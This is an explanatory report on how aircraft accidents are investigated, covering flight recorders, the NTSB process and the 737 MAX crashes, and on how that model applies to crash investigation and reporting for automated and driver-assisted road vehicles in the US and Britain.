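# Accident investigation for automated vehicles on the aviation model: recorders, causes and public access to logs

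## How aircraft accidents are investigated

An aircraft accident investigation is an official inquiry into why an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, and how to prevent it from happening again. The first national agency for such investigations dates from 1915. Today the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the common rules. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates aircraft accidents and selected accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its road cases now include crashes of cars that were steering themselves. The NTSB (2026) wrote to the Ford Motor Company in April after investigating fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford's hands-free driving system was running when the cars struck stationary vehicles.

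*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) argues that robots moving among the public, including autonomous vehicles, should get investigations as rigorous as those for aircraft and trains. The work this would require for a car depends on what aviation investigators do, which involves much more than finding the black box.

### An inquiry without blame

A safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents and is separate from any decision about blame or liability. The international rules for it are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition, makes prevention the sole objective. Courts and licensing authorities may still examine the same crash, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to stay separate from the safety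 investigation.

An investigator needs a mechanic to admit to skipping a step, or a pilot to explain a decision that looks bad in hindsight, and neither has much reason to talk if the notes go to a prosecutor or an employer. Winfield and colleagues point out that airline safety departments, for the same reason, keep what staff tell them away from line managers and disciplinary procedures. Voluntary reporting schemes depend on the same protection.

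Protections against using accident evidence to punish people have limits. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed longer cockpit recordings, a pilots' union objected that some countries use such recordings to prosecute crews, regardless of what Annex 13 requires. The FAA's own rules forbid it to use a cockpit recording to fine a pilot or act against a pilot's licence. But the agency conceded in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back. The NTSB does not investigate guilt, but if a crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the local police lead the investigation.

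Accident investigators need independence from the regulator as much as from the courts. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974. The department contains the FAA, which certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. According to *What Is The NTSB*, the separation was made because investigators often have to examine the role of agencies like the FAA in an accident. Five board members head the NTSB for staggered five-year terms. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

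### From the first call to the board's vote

An investigation begins with a notification, and US airlines must report certain accidents to the NTSB immediately. If the accident ended the flight, the federal regulation *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR) also requires the airline to remove the flight recorder from the aircraft and keep its data for at least 60 days.

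Annex 13 assigns roles when a crash involves more than one country. The country where the aircraft crashed runs the investigation, though it may hand over all or part of it. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each appoint an accredited representative. A country that lost many citizens may send an expert, who can visit the site and see the facts the investigating country releases. For example, when a Boeing crashes in Indonesia, Indonesia runs the investigation and the NTSB takes part.

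For accidents in the United States, the NTSB sends a "go-team" of specialists on a rota who must be reachable around the clock. The investigator-in-charge, a career employee, leads the team, and a board member accompanies it as spokesperson. The work at the site usually takes four to ten days, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), a guide for companies involved in an accident. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that the largest cases can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen organisations.

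Each specialist leads a group responsible for a defined part of the evidence, and the NTSB's description of its go-team lists the usual groups for an aircraft accident. The structures group documents the wreckage and calculates impact angles, which help to establish the aircraft's final course and attitude. The powerplants group examines the engines. The operations group reconstructs the flight and the crew's duties over the preceding days, while the human performance group covers fatigue, medication, training, workload and cockpit design. Other groups cover the hydraulic and electrical systems, the weather, air traffic control, and who survived and how. The recorder groups work in Washington. When work at the site is finished, some groups continue elsewhere, with engine specialists going to a teardown at the manufacturer's plant and operations specialists to the airline's training base.

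The NTSB could not staff all this alone, so it relies on parties, which are organisations admitted to an investigation to supply technical help under its rules. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation case. The NTSB chooses the others, typically the airline, the airframe and engine makers and the unions, and accepts only people with useful technical knowledge. Lawyers and others in litigation roles may not take part.

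The company that designed a failed component knows the most about it, but may also face hundreds of lawsuits over the accident. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation study from 2000, warned that such conflicts of interest could compromise investigations and urged the NTSB to find more of its expertise elsewhere. To limit this conflict, the board lets parties help establish the facts and check their group's factual report for accuracy, but only the NTSB analyses the facts, determines the cause and makes recommendations. Toward the end of the investigation, each party may submit its own proposed findings, which it must share with every other party and which the board makes public.

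Parties also agree to give information to the investigator-in-charge before anyone outside the inquiry gets it, and not to speculate about causes. For example, the NTSB says a manufacturer may tell reporters how many of its aircraft are in service but may not insist that its equipment had no part in the accident. The board itself releases only facts in the early days of an investigation.

The investigating country is supposed to produce a preliminary report within 30 days and may publish it or keep it confidential. In the United States, the NTSB later publishes the evidence in the docket, the public file of factual reports and other material from an investigation. If the NTSB holds a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath, it releases the group reports on the first day. Otherwise it releases them when it opens the docket. Outsiders can often read the evidence months before the board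 reaches a view on it.

Staff meanwhile piece together the sequence of events and draft a final report. In a major case, the board members debate the draft at a public meeting, amend it and vote. The report centers on the probable cause, the NTSB's formal statement of what caused the accident, usually followed by contributing factors. The agency handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and most never reach the board members because the director of the relevant office can approve a report under delegated authority. Annex 13 encourages a public final report within 12 months. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months.

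The board can address recommendations to anyone able to act on them, and it may issue urgent ones before it has finished investigating. It cannot enforce them, and Airways' *how ntsb aviation accident investigations work* notes that the FAA, airlines and manufacturers do not have to comply. The board can, however, ask for a written reply, grade it and publish the grade. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, an article for the trade site AVweb, that the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The recommendations followed the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport. One of the 11 responses concerned equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft.

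### How the recorders came about

US regulators tried to require crash recorders before the technology was ready. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history by an NTSB recorder specialist, begins with a run of airline crashes in the early 1940s. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents, drafted a rule requiring a recorder, postponed it three times and withdrew it in 1944 because wartime shortages had prevented development. A second rule, from 1947, lasted a year. Regulators judged the technology ready in 1957, and from July 1958 larger airliners flying above 25,000 feet had to carry a flight data recorder (FDR), a crash-protected unit that continuously stores flight and system measurements. These early recorders stored altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time.

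These recorders scratched traces on metal foil with a stylus. The foil advanced six inches an hour, so the last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators read it through a microscope. They could often work out what an aircraft had done, but usually not why.

Cockpit sound recording developed differently. David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Melbourne, was helping to investigate the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. According to DST's *David Warren*, a profile by Australia's defence research agency, it occurred to him that a recording from just before the crash would be extremely useful, and he remembered a miniature recorder that he had wanted for music. He circulated the idea in 1954. According to eMelbourne's *Black Box Flight Recorder*, local manufacturers refused to take on a device that the authorities had not yet approved,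 and development began overseas only after a visiting British official intervened in 1958. No patent prevented the British firm Davall from using Warren's work, and it later sold a successful recorder based on it, the "red egg" described in Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*. In the United States, jet and turboprop airliners had to carry a cockpit voice recorder (CVR), the crash-protected unit that stores cockpit sound, from July 1966.

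The first FDRs often failed at the one thing that distinguished them from ordinary instruments. Many sat in the cockpit area or the wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed them. Regulators moved them to the tail and toughened the tests, and they toughened them again after magnetic tape, the medium of the 1970s, proved vulnerable to long fires. Solid-state memory arrived in the late 1980s and removed the moving parts. The standards that Grossi sets out follow the history of things going wrong:

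| Test | First FDR standard | Revised standard, 1960s | Solid-state recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 100 g | 1,000 g for 5 milliseconds | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Intense fire (1,100°C) | Half the unit, 30 minutes | Half the unit, 30 minutes | Whole unit, 30 or 60 minutes |
| Long, cooler fire | None | None | 260°C for 10 hours |
| Static crush | None | 5,000 lb for 5 minutes on each axis | 5,000 lb for 5 minutes on each axis |
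| Penetration | None | 500 lb dropped 10 ft onto a quarter-inch point | 500 lb dropped 10 ft onto a quarter-inch point |
| Sea water | 36 hours | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deep-water pressure | None | None | Equal to 20,000 ft |

An acoustic beacon helps searchers to find a recorder under water. It starts on immersion and transmits for at least 30 days.

A recorder may survive a crash but have stopped before the flight ended. On Swissair 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after smoke filled the cockpit, both recorders lost power nearly six minutes before impact. US and Canadian investigators asked for backup power that would last ten minutes. The FAA agreed within days and promised a proposed rule by the end of the summer, but didn't publish one until February 2005.

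Investigators sometimes manage without the FDR. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the FDR's tape. The crew's remarks on the CVR pointed to a thrust reverser, the device that redirects engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. The engine control units contained memory chips that were not designed to survive a crash or help an investigation. Investigators removed the damaged chips, mounted them on a laboratory unit and read the stored fault messages, which showed that the left engine's reverser had deployed in flight.

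### What the recorders hold today

US airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 parameters, and new Boeing 737s must record 91. The eCFR list includes time, altitude, the force of the pilots' hands and feet on the controls, and whether the autopilot was on and in which mode. It also includes both control inputs and their results, such as the position of the pitch trim control in the cockpit and the position of the trim surface on the tail. The recorder runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and retains 25 hours of data. Many recorders record far more than the law requires, and the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* puts the extra items at over 1,000 on some aircraft.

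Flight recorders store little data by modern standards. Grossi gives the usual rate for a tape-based digital recorder as 64 words of 12 bits each second, so 25 hours comes to less than nine megabytes. The solid-state units he describes record four times as much. A recorder's usefulness depends on which measurements it stores, and accidents have largely determined that choice. Investigators of two Boeing 737 crashes, United 585 at Colorado Springs and USAir 427 near Pittsburgh, had too little information about the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the rudder and other surfaces. The NTSB asked for those measurements to be recorded and for every 737 to be urgently refitted by the end of 1995. The FAA refused the urgent refit but required the measurements in a 1997 rule with later deadlines. The three extra parameters for the 737 all concern the rudder system. Grossi says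 that for decades before that, the regulator had rejected requests for better recorders, mainly because of cost.

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) records the pilots' voices, radio calls and other sounds picked up by the microphone between the two seats. Investigators can use clicks, warning tones and engine noise to work out the engine speed or when the landing gear came down. A committee drawn from the NTSB, the FAA and the parties to the investigation listens to the recording and writes a transcript. The NTSB releases the relevant parts of the transcript to the public, but US law bars it from releasing the audio. Neither the CVR nor the flight data recorder has to store the local time, so investigators line the two up with each other and with air traffic control recordings by matching events common to all of them, such as a pilot pressing the transmit button.

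The main weakness of the CVR has been its short recording time. It records in a loop, and until recently US rules required it to keep only the last two hours. That is enough when a crash cuts the power, but if the aircraft flies on after an incident, or sits at the gate with its systems running, the recorder can overwrite the evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco where other airliners were waiting, descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. The recording was overwritten before the airline realized how serious the incident was, so the NTSB had no direct evidence of what the pilots had thought they were looking at. The board recommended 25-hour recorders the following year and listed 14 events with overwritten recordings since 2003. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. That same month an Alaska Airlines 737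 lost a door plug in flight, and its cockpit audio was overwritten. This led the FAA to issue guidance on preserving recordings, which Godlewski (2026) reported in July in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*.

ICAO and the European Union have required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large new aircraft since January 2021. In the United States, Congress passed a law requiring them in May 2024, and the FAA issued its own rule in February 2026. New airliners have needed the longer recorder since 16 May 2025, and smaller types follow in 2027 and 2029. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* gives existing airliners until 16 May 2030. The FAA estimated that a 25-hour unit would add no more than about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft. It left refitting out of its own rule, partly because new units for the whole existing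 fleet would cost about $580 million. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy objections, and some of them argued that crews who know a full day's talk is recorded will speak less freely, which is itself a safety risk. The FAA judged that the recordings' value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how investigators can use these parameters when they suspect that software contributed to a crash. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, less than twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) investigated the Lion Air crash, and Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau investigated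 the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States.

Divers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder within days. An airliner has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high value warns of a stall. From the start of the recording, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. From lift-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, began to trim the nose down although neither pilot had touched the trim switch. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, but some seconds later the nose-down trim began again, and this happened more than twenty times. Near the end, the first officer took the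 controls, made shorter corrections than the captain had, and could not keep the nose up.

The Ethiopian trace showed the same pattern. Just after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right vane read about 15. An automatic nose-down command then ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where one unit is one degree of tail movement. The pilots trimmed back up a little, and a second command moved it to 0.4. They trimmed up again and cut electrical power to the trim motor. The recorder then logged a third command but no stabiliser movement. Because it recorded both, investigators could tell that the software was still issuing commands and that the crew had disconnected the motor. About half a minute before the end, short nose-up inputs from the trim switches moved the stabiliser again, which indicated that the power was back on. The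 last automatic command came five seconds later.

Those numbers matched one piece of software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes just over nine seconds. If a pilot trimmed against it, it could activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped.

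The KNKT identified the mechanism fairly quickly from the trace, but it needed evidence from outside the recorder to explain why a vane was wrong and why one wrong vane was enough to cause the crash. Mechanics had fitted the left vane the day before the crash, and the investigators traced it to a repair shop in Florida that had miscalibrated it. The FDR also held data from the previous evening's flight, on which the same fault had appeared. That crew had cut the trim power and landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log left out the shaking control column and the steps they had taken, so the next crew had little information about the fault.

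The inquiry then moved from the vane to the design of MCAS, which took its reading from one sensor at a time. A warning that the two vanes disagreed did not work on most of the fleet because of a software error. The inquiry also examined certification, where Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted trim and counter it within seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the trim movement but not the sensor failure behind it, which also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Real crews had to identify the trim problem while dealing with these other effects. No one had told them about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight manual and the training. The KNKT's final report of October 2019 lists nine contributing factors involving the manufacturer, the regulator's process, the repair shop, the airline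 and the crew. The KNKT did not rank these factors, and theories of accident causation differ on how to weigh them.

The Ethiopian inquiry took until December 2022 to issue its final report, which gave MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause. The NTSB accepted this, but held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures and that the report should have examined their performance. The two agencies also disagreed about why the angle-of-attack vane failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB blamed a collision with an object, most likely a bird. Both had the same recorder trace, which shows a jump in the sensor value that is compatible with either explanation.

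The Lion Air investigators found the fault before the second crash, but they had no power to ground the aircraft. The KNKT had published the Lion Air trace by the end of November 2018, and the FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for runaway trim. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee later made public, estimated that without a software fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and regulators grounded it only after the second crash. The FAA let it return in November 2020, with simulator training for pilots and an MCAS that compares both vanes and acts once per event.

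### Automated road vehicles

Responsibility for car safety in the United States is also split between an agency that finds causes and one that can order changes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but a human driver must supervise. Ford's hands-free system and most of the "self-driving" features on sale are Level 2. From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task while engaged and is called an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as a mapped city, and Level 5 has no such conditions. The NTSB may investigate a crash at any level, determine its probable cause and recommend changes, but it rarely does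 so, as it conducts only about 60 investigations a year across road, rail, sea and pipelines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes the safety standards for vehicles, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. Unlike the FAA, it does not approve a design before sale; manufacturers certify their own cars. In its letters of April 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and data recording in new Level 2 cars and requested an answer within 90 days, but NHTSA decides whether to write such rules.

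## Learning of a vehicle crash and deciding who investigates it

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every accident an airline reports. Road crashes are far too common for the board to investigate them all. US police record about six million a year, roughly 5,000 for every aviation accident or incident the NTSB handles, and about 40,000 people die in them. For highway crashes, the law therefore lets the board select cases in cooperation with the state where the crash happened. The UK Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026 also says that investigating every collision in depth is impractical.

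Volume is much less of a problem for crashes in which automation was running. Figures in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the report on the two Ford crashes, imply that companies reported about 2,900 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. That is about 640 a year, roughly half the NTSB's aviation caseload. An agency of the NTSB's size could at least open a file on each crash if it learned of them all.

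Cars also reach the public without the prior approval that aircraft designs need. An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a design meets the airworthiness standards to get a type certificate, and later design changes need approval too. After a crash, investigators can compare what happened with what the maker told the regulator, as the Lion Air inquiry did with Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks compliance with the federal safety standards only afterwards, by buying and testing a sample.

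There may be no standard for certifying driver assistance systems. When Ford built the two cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, no minimum federal standard covered their lane centring, adaptive cruise control or automatic emergency braking. Investigators of such a crash have no regulator's file describing how the system should behave, so they have to ask the company. Many cars now receive software updates wirelessly, so the company may also have changed the system since the sale.

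### How the NTSB chooses

Severity alone does not explain which road cases the board takes. Its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* has two completed cases. In one, a test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the other, a low-speed shuttle crashed in Las Vegas in November 2017, on its first day of carrying passengers. In April 2026 the list also had two open cases, both from that January and both involving driverless Waymo cars. In Santa Monica, California, one struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone. In Austin, Texas, another passed a school bus that was loading children, and the NTSB mentions no collision in its summary.

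The board appears to favour crashes that involve new technology or a failure that could recur across a whole fleet. It also returns to the same subject until it has a case for changing the rules. The first fatal Level 2 crash it investigated was at Williston, Florida, in 2016. It has since investigated several more in which drivers had stopped paying attention, and its 2026 recommendations build on those it made after Williston. A few thorough investigations can show how a system fails, but measuring how often it fails requires counting crashes, which is NHTSA's job.

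### Who else investigates

The police usually arrive first, and their aim is to enforce the law. In Philadelphia, state troopers interviewed two drivers and a witness at the scene, recovered data from other cars' airbag modules and obtained a warrant for the Ford driver's blood. NTSB investigators, who heard of the crash 30 days later, relied heavily on this work. The board admitted the police as a party in both Ford cases. Its inquiries avoid assigning blame, but they therefore used evidence that officers had gathered partly for that purpose. In Philadelphia, the police could not establish what the driving system had been doing.

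The NTSB can subpoena records and testimony. NHTSA's investigations are narrower. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, usually by comparing many crashes and complaints about one model. When a crash has several causes, the office mainly studies it for evidence about the vehicle. NHTSA can require any company to answer questions or file reports, and it can seek civil penalties and order recalls.

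NHTSA also runs the Special Crash Investigations programme, which sends specialists to examine individual crashes, often ones involving new technology. The specialists publish technical findings and do not assign fault. They need to hear of a crash before someone repairs or scraps the car. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to continue collecting crash reports, gives this need as one reason older reporting rules were too slow.

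State regulators control who may operate driverless vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues permits for testing and deployment, requires permit holders to report collisions, and can suspend a permit within weeks of a crash, as it did with General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. An ordinary Level 2 car doesn't need one of these permits because the law treats the person behind the wheel as its driver.

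The company that made the vehicle cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but it often has the best evidence. It holds the data the car transmitted and employs engineers who can interpret that data. It may also reach witnesses whom officials do not. Ford's representatives spoke to the driver in the San Antonio crash, while NTSB investigators never interviewed him. A company has good reasons to find and fix a fault, but its inquiry also serves to meet its legal duties and defend it against lawsuits.

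### What companies must report

Most of these investigators depend on someone telling them that automation was involved. NHTSA relies mainly on its Standing General Order (SGO), first issued in June 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. Reports under the agency's older early-warning rules came only quarterly, covered deaths only where someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automation.

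The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to vehicle makers, developers of the driving systems and companies that operate ADS vehicles. It covers a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the driver took the wheel, or the system switched itself off, just before impact. An attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts, even if the system did not engage.

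On a motorway, a car at 70 mph covers more than half a mile in thirty seconds. In some reported crashes, a human driver will have been in full control for most of that distance, so a report does not mean that the automation caused the crash.

Whether the company must report, and how fast, depends on the outcome and on the type of system:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | ADS | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
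| Death, or anyone taken to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Impact with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Airbag deployment | Report | Report | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Vehicle tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Report | 5 calendar days after notice |
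| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report | 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | Report | 15th of the following month |

The injury, airbag deployment or tow-away need not involve the automated vehicle. If an automated car cuts across another car and makes it swerve into a barrier, the crash can be reportable even though the automated car touched nothing. Under the current order, a tow-away is a trigger only for ADS vehicles. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes still lists it as a trigger for Level 2 cars, which was the rule before the amendment.

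The five days start when the company receives "notice", which the order defines broadly to include information from a vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report without waiting to confirm the facts. If it later learns something materially different, for example about whether the system was engaged, it must file an update by the middle of the next month. Late or untruthful reporting can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, though companies may ask it to withhold parts.

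Before June 2025, a company had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. NHTSA explains that this rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to call the agency directly about the most serious crashes. The June 2025 amendment removed duplicate reports and monthly statements that there was nothing to report, and NHTSA now puts the yearly burden at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. But companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that wrecks a car without injuring anyone or setting off an airbag, and counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

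The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, so it will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### The crashes that makers miss

The extra four days matter less than how long a company can take to learn of a crash. The order does not require companies to detect crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked it for details. The car in Philadelphia had called 911 through the driver's phone, but the data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise, the hands-free system, was on. The NTSB itself was notified 19 days after the San Antonio crash and 30 days after the Philadelphia crash.

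The national figures suggest that Ford was not unusual. From July 2021 to December 2025, the NTSB counted 2,439 Level 2 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the total. The other makers' totals were far lower:

| Level 2 reports, July 2021 to December 2025 | Number of makers |
|---|---|
| 2,439 (Tesla) | 1 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 |
| 10 to 31 | 8 |
| Fewer than 10 | 9 |

Carmakers other than Tesla also sold many such cars. A study by NHTSA and nine of them, which together account for 80% of the US passenger fleet, found lane centring on 54% of their 2023 models.

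Much of the gap comes from telematics, the data a vehicle sends wirelessly to its maker or operator. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports, while the NTSB's percentages imply that the other makers together learned of only about a quarter of theirs that way. Without the reports that began with telematics, Tesla has about 415 and the other makers together have a little over 300. Excluding them all overcorrects, because Tesla would have heard of some of those crashes by other means. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Tesla's apparent lead in crashes exists because Tesla detects more of them.

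Ford's records support this reading. The company filed 35 reports over the whole period and attributed only two to telematics. One involved a test of a system under development, and in the other, according to the written description, the driver had reported the crash. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 reports, and the source for 11 is unknown. Ford had not designed its telematics to detect reportable crashes, and the data did not show whether the airbags had deployed.

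The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It said differences between the systems may explain part of the disparity. How much people use the systems also matters, but the database doesn't show this because companies do not report how many miles their cars drive with automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to require mileage figures, then closed that recommendation in 2026 and graded the agency's action unacceptable. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and is working with them to correct the entries.

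These gaps make the raw counts a poor way to compare manufacturers. They also give manufacturers a reason to monitor their cars less, since those that monitor closely must file more reports and look more dangerous to the public.

As a remedy, the NTSB recommended (H-26-2) that NHTSA require every new passenger car capable of Level 2 driving to have a telematic system that notifies the manufacturer of any crash meeting the SGO's criteria. The board reasoned that manufacturers would identify these crashes much more reliably if cars reported when an airbag or seat-belt tensioner fired and whether the automation was on or had just been on. Automatic crash notification is already widespread. The European Union has required it in new car models since 2018, and 16 carmakers offer it free, usually for five years, on at least some of their 2024 models in the United States.

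Under a requirement of this kind, Ford would probably have learned of both fatal crashes within minutes, provided the cars had a signal. It would leave other gaps. A car can sense that an airbag has fired, but it cannot detect that a passenger went to hospital an hour later, and a collision with a pedestrian may be too gentle to set off any restraint. The rule would cover only new cars, so crashes involving older ones would go undetected for years. The message would also go to the manufacturer, so NHTSA and the NTSB would hear of the crash from the company whose product they might investigate.

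### Tesla and the Mountain View inquiry

The NTSB's 2018 dispute with Tesla shows how awkward that dependence can become. On 23 March a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The board made Tesla a party to the investigation, and Tesla's representative signed the usual agreement not to release investigative information, but Tesla published crash data anyway. On 6 April the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to explain the rules and warn him that companies that break them usually lose party status. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party.

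Within days Tesla issued another press statement without telling the board. In a letter to Musk dated 12 April, the NTSB (2018) said the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. The letter confirmed that the board had revoked Tesla's party status, as Sumwalt had told Musk by telephone the day before. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the company instead said it had withdrawn, a move that pre-empted its removal and left it free to speak publicly. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla then accused the board of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" and said it would complain to Congress.

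Removal is the main penalty for breaking the party agreement. It ended Tesla's formal role in establishing the facts and left the NTSB without ready help from the people who understood the car best. The NTSB still needed Tesla's data, and said in a press release, reproduced in AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla Banned from NTSB Investigation of TeslaX Fatal Crash Due to Violations* (2018), that it expected the company to cooperate with future requests. Tesla also remained a party to two other NTSB investigations in California, into a crash near Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest.

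The NTSB finished the Mountain View investigation without Tesla as a party and in 2020 recommended that NHTSA evaluate the company's system for defects, so excluding a maker need not stop an inquiry. But the board can subpoena documents more easily than it can get unwilling engineers to explain them. In the Ford cases, the company stayed a party throughout, and the NTSB said that without Ford's help neither the board nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on when the cars crashed. For an aircraft, by contrast, the NTSB can read the flight data recorder in its own laboratory.

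### Inspectors in Britain and teams in Finland

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for investigators with stronger powers over companies. It requires the transport secretary to appoint civil servants as inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. Inspectors may report findings from which a reader could infer blame, but they may not express an opinion on it.

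An inspector may require anyone to hand over information or to leave evidence untouched. With a warrant, or without one in urgent cases, an inspector may also search premises, use a computer to access data, and seize items when copying them would not be enough. These powers extend to the police, and an inspector may insist on interviewing a witness first, even one whom officers suspect of a crime. Obstructing an inspector, knowingly giving false information, or improperly disclosing material that an inspector has obtained carries up to two years in prison.

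The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, says the department will model the inspectors on Britain's existing air, marine and rail accident branches. They will make non-binding recommendations, as the NTSB does. A separate body will enforce the rules against companies, and a data firewall will stop it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. The department expects inspectors to use compulsion only as a last resort. It also asked how they could obtain evidence held abroad, which matters because a foreign company may keep a car's data on servers outside Britain.

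British inspectors will be able to investigate near misses, but only those involving a vehicle the government has authorised as self-driving. Authorisation brings cars closer to the aviation model, because the transport secretary must judge before deployment that a vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A Level 2 car cannot qualify because it needs a driver to monitor it, so a crash like the one in San Antonio would normally fall outside the inspectors' remit if it happened in Britain.

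The Road Safety Investigation Branch, which the government plans for road collisions in general, might look into such a crash instead. The branch would look for patterns in police, health and vehicle data and would not try to attend every scene. Neither body was operating by mid-2026. The sections of the act that create the inspectors were not in force on 12 June, and the government expects to complete the wider framework in the second half of 2027. In a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question on 8 June, Greenwood (2026, *Road Safety Investigation Branch*) said the branch's operating model was still undecided.

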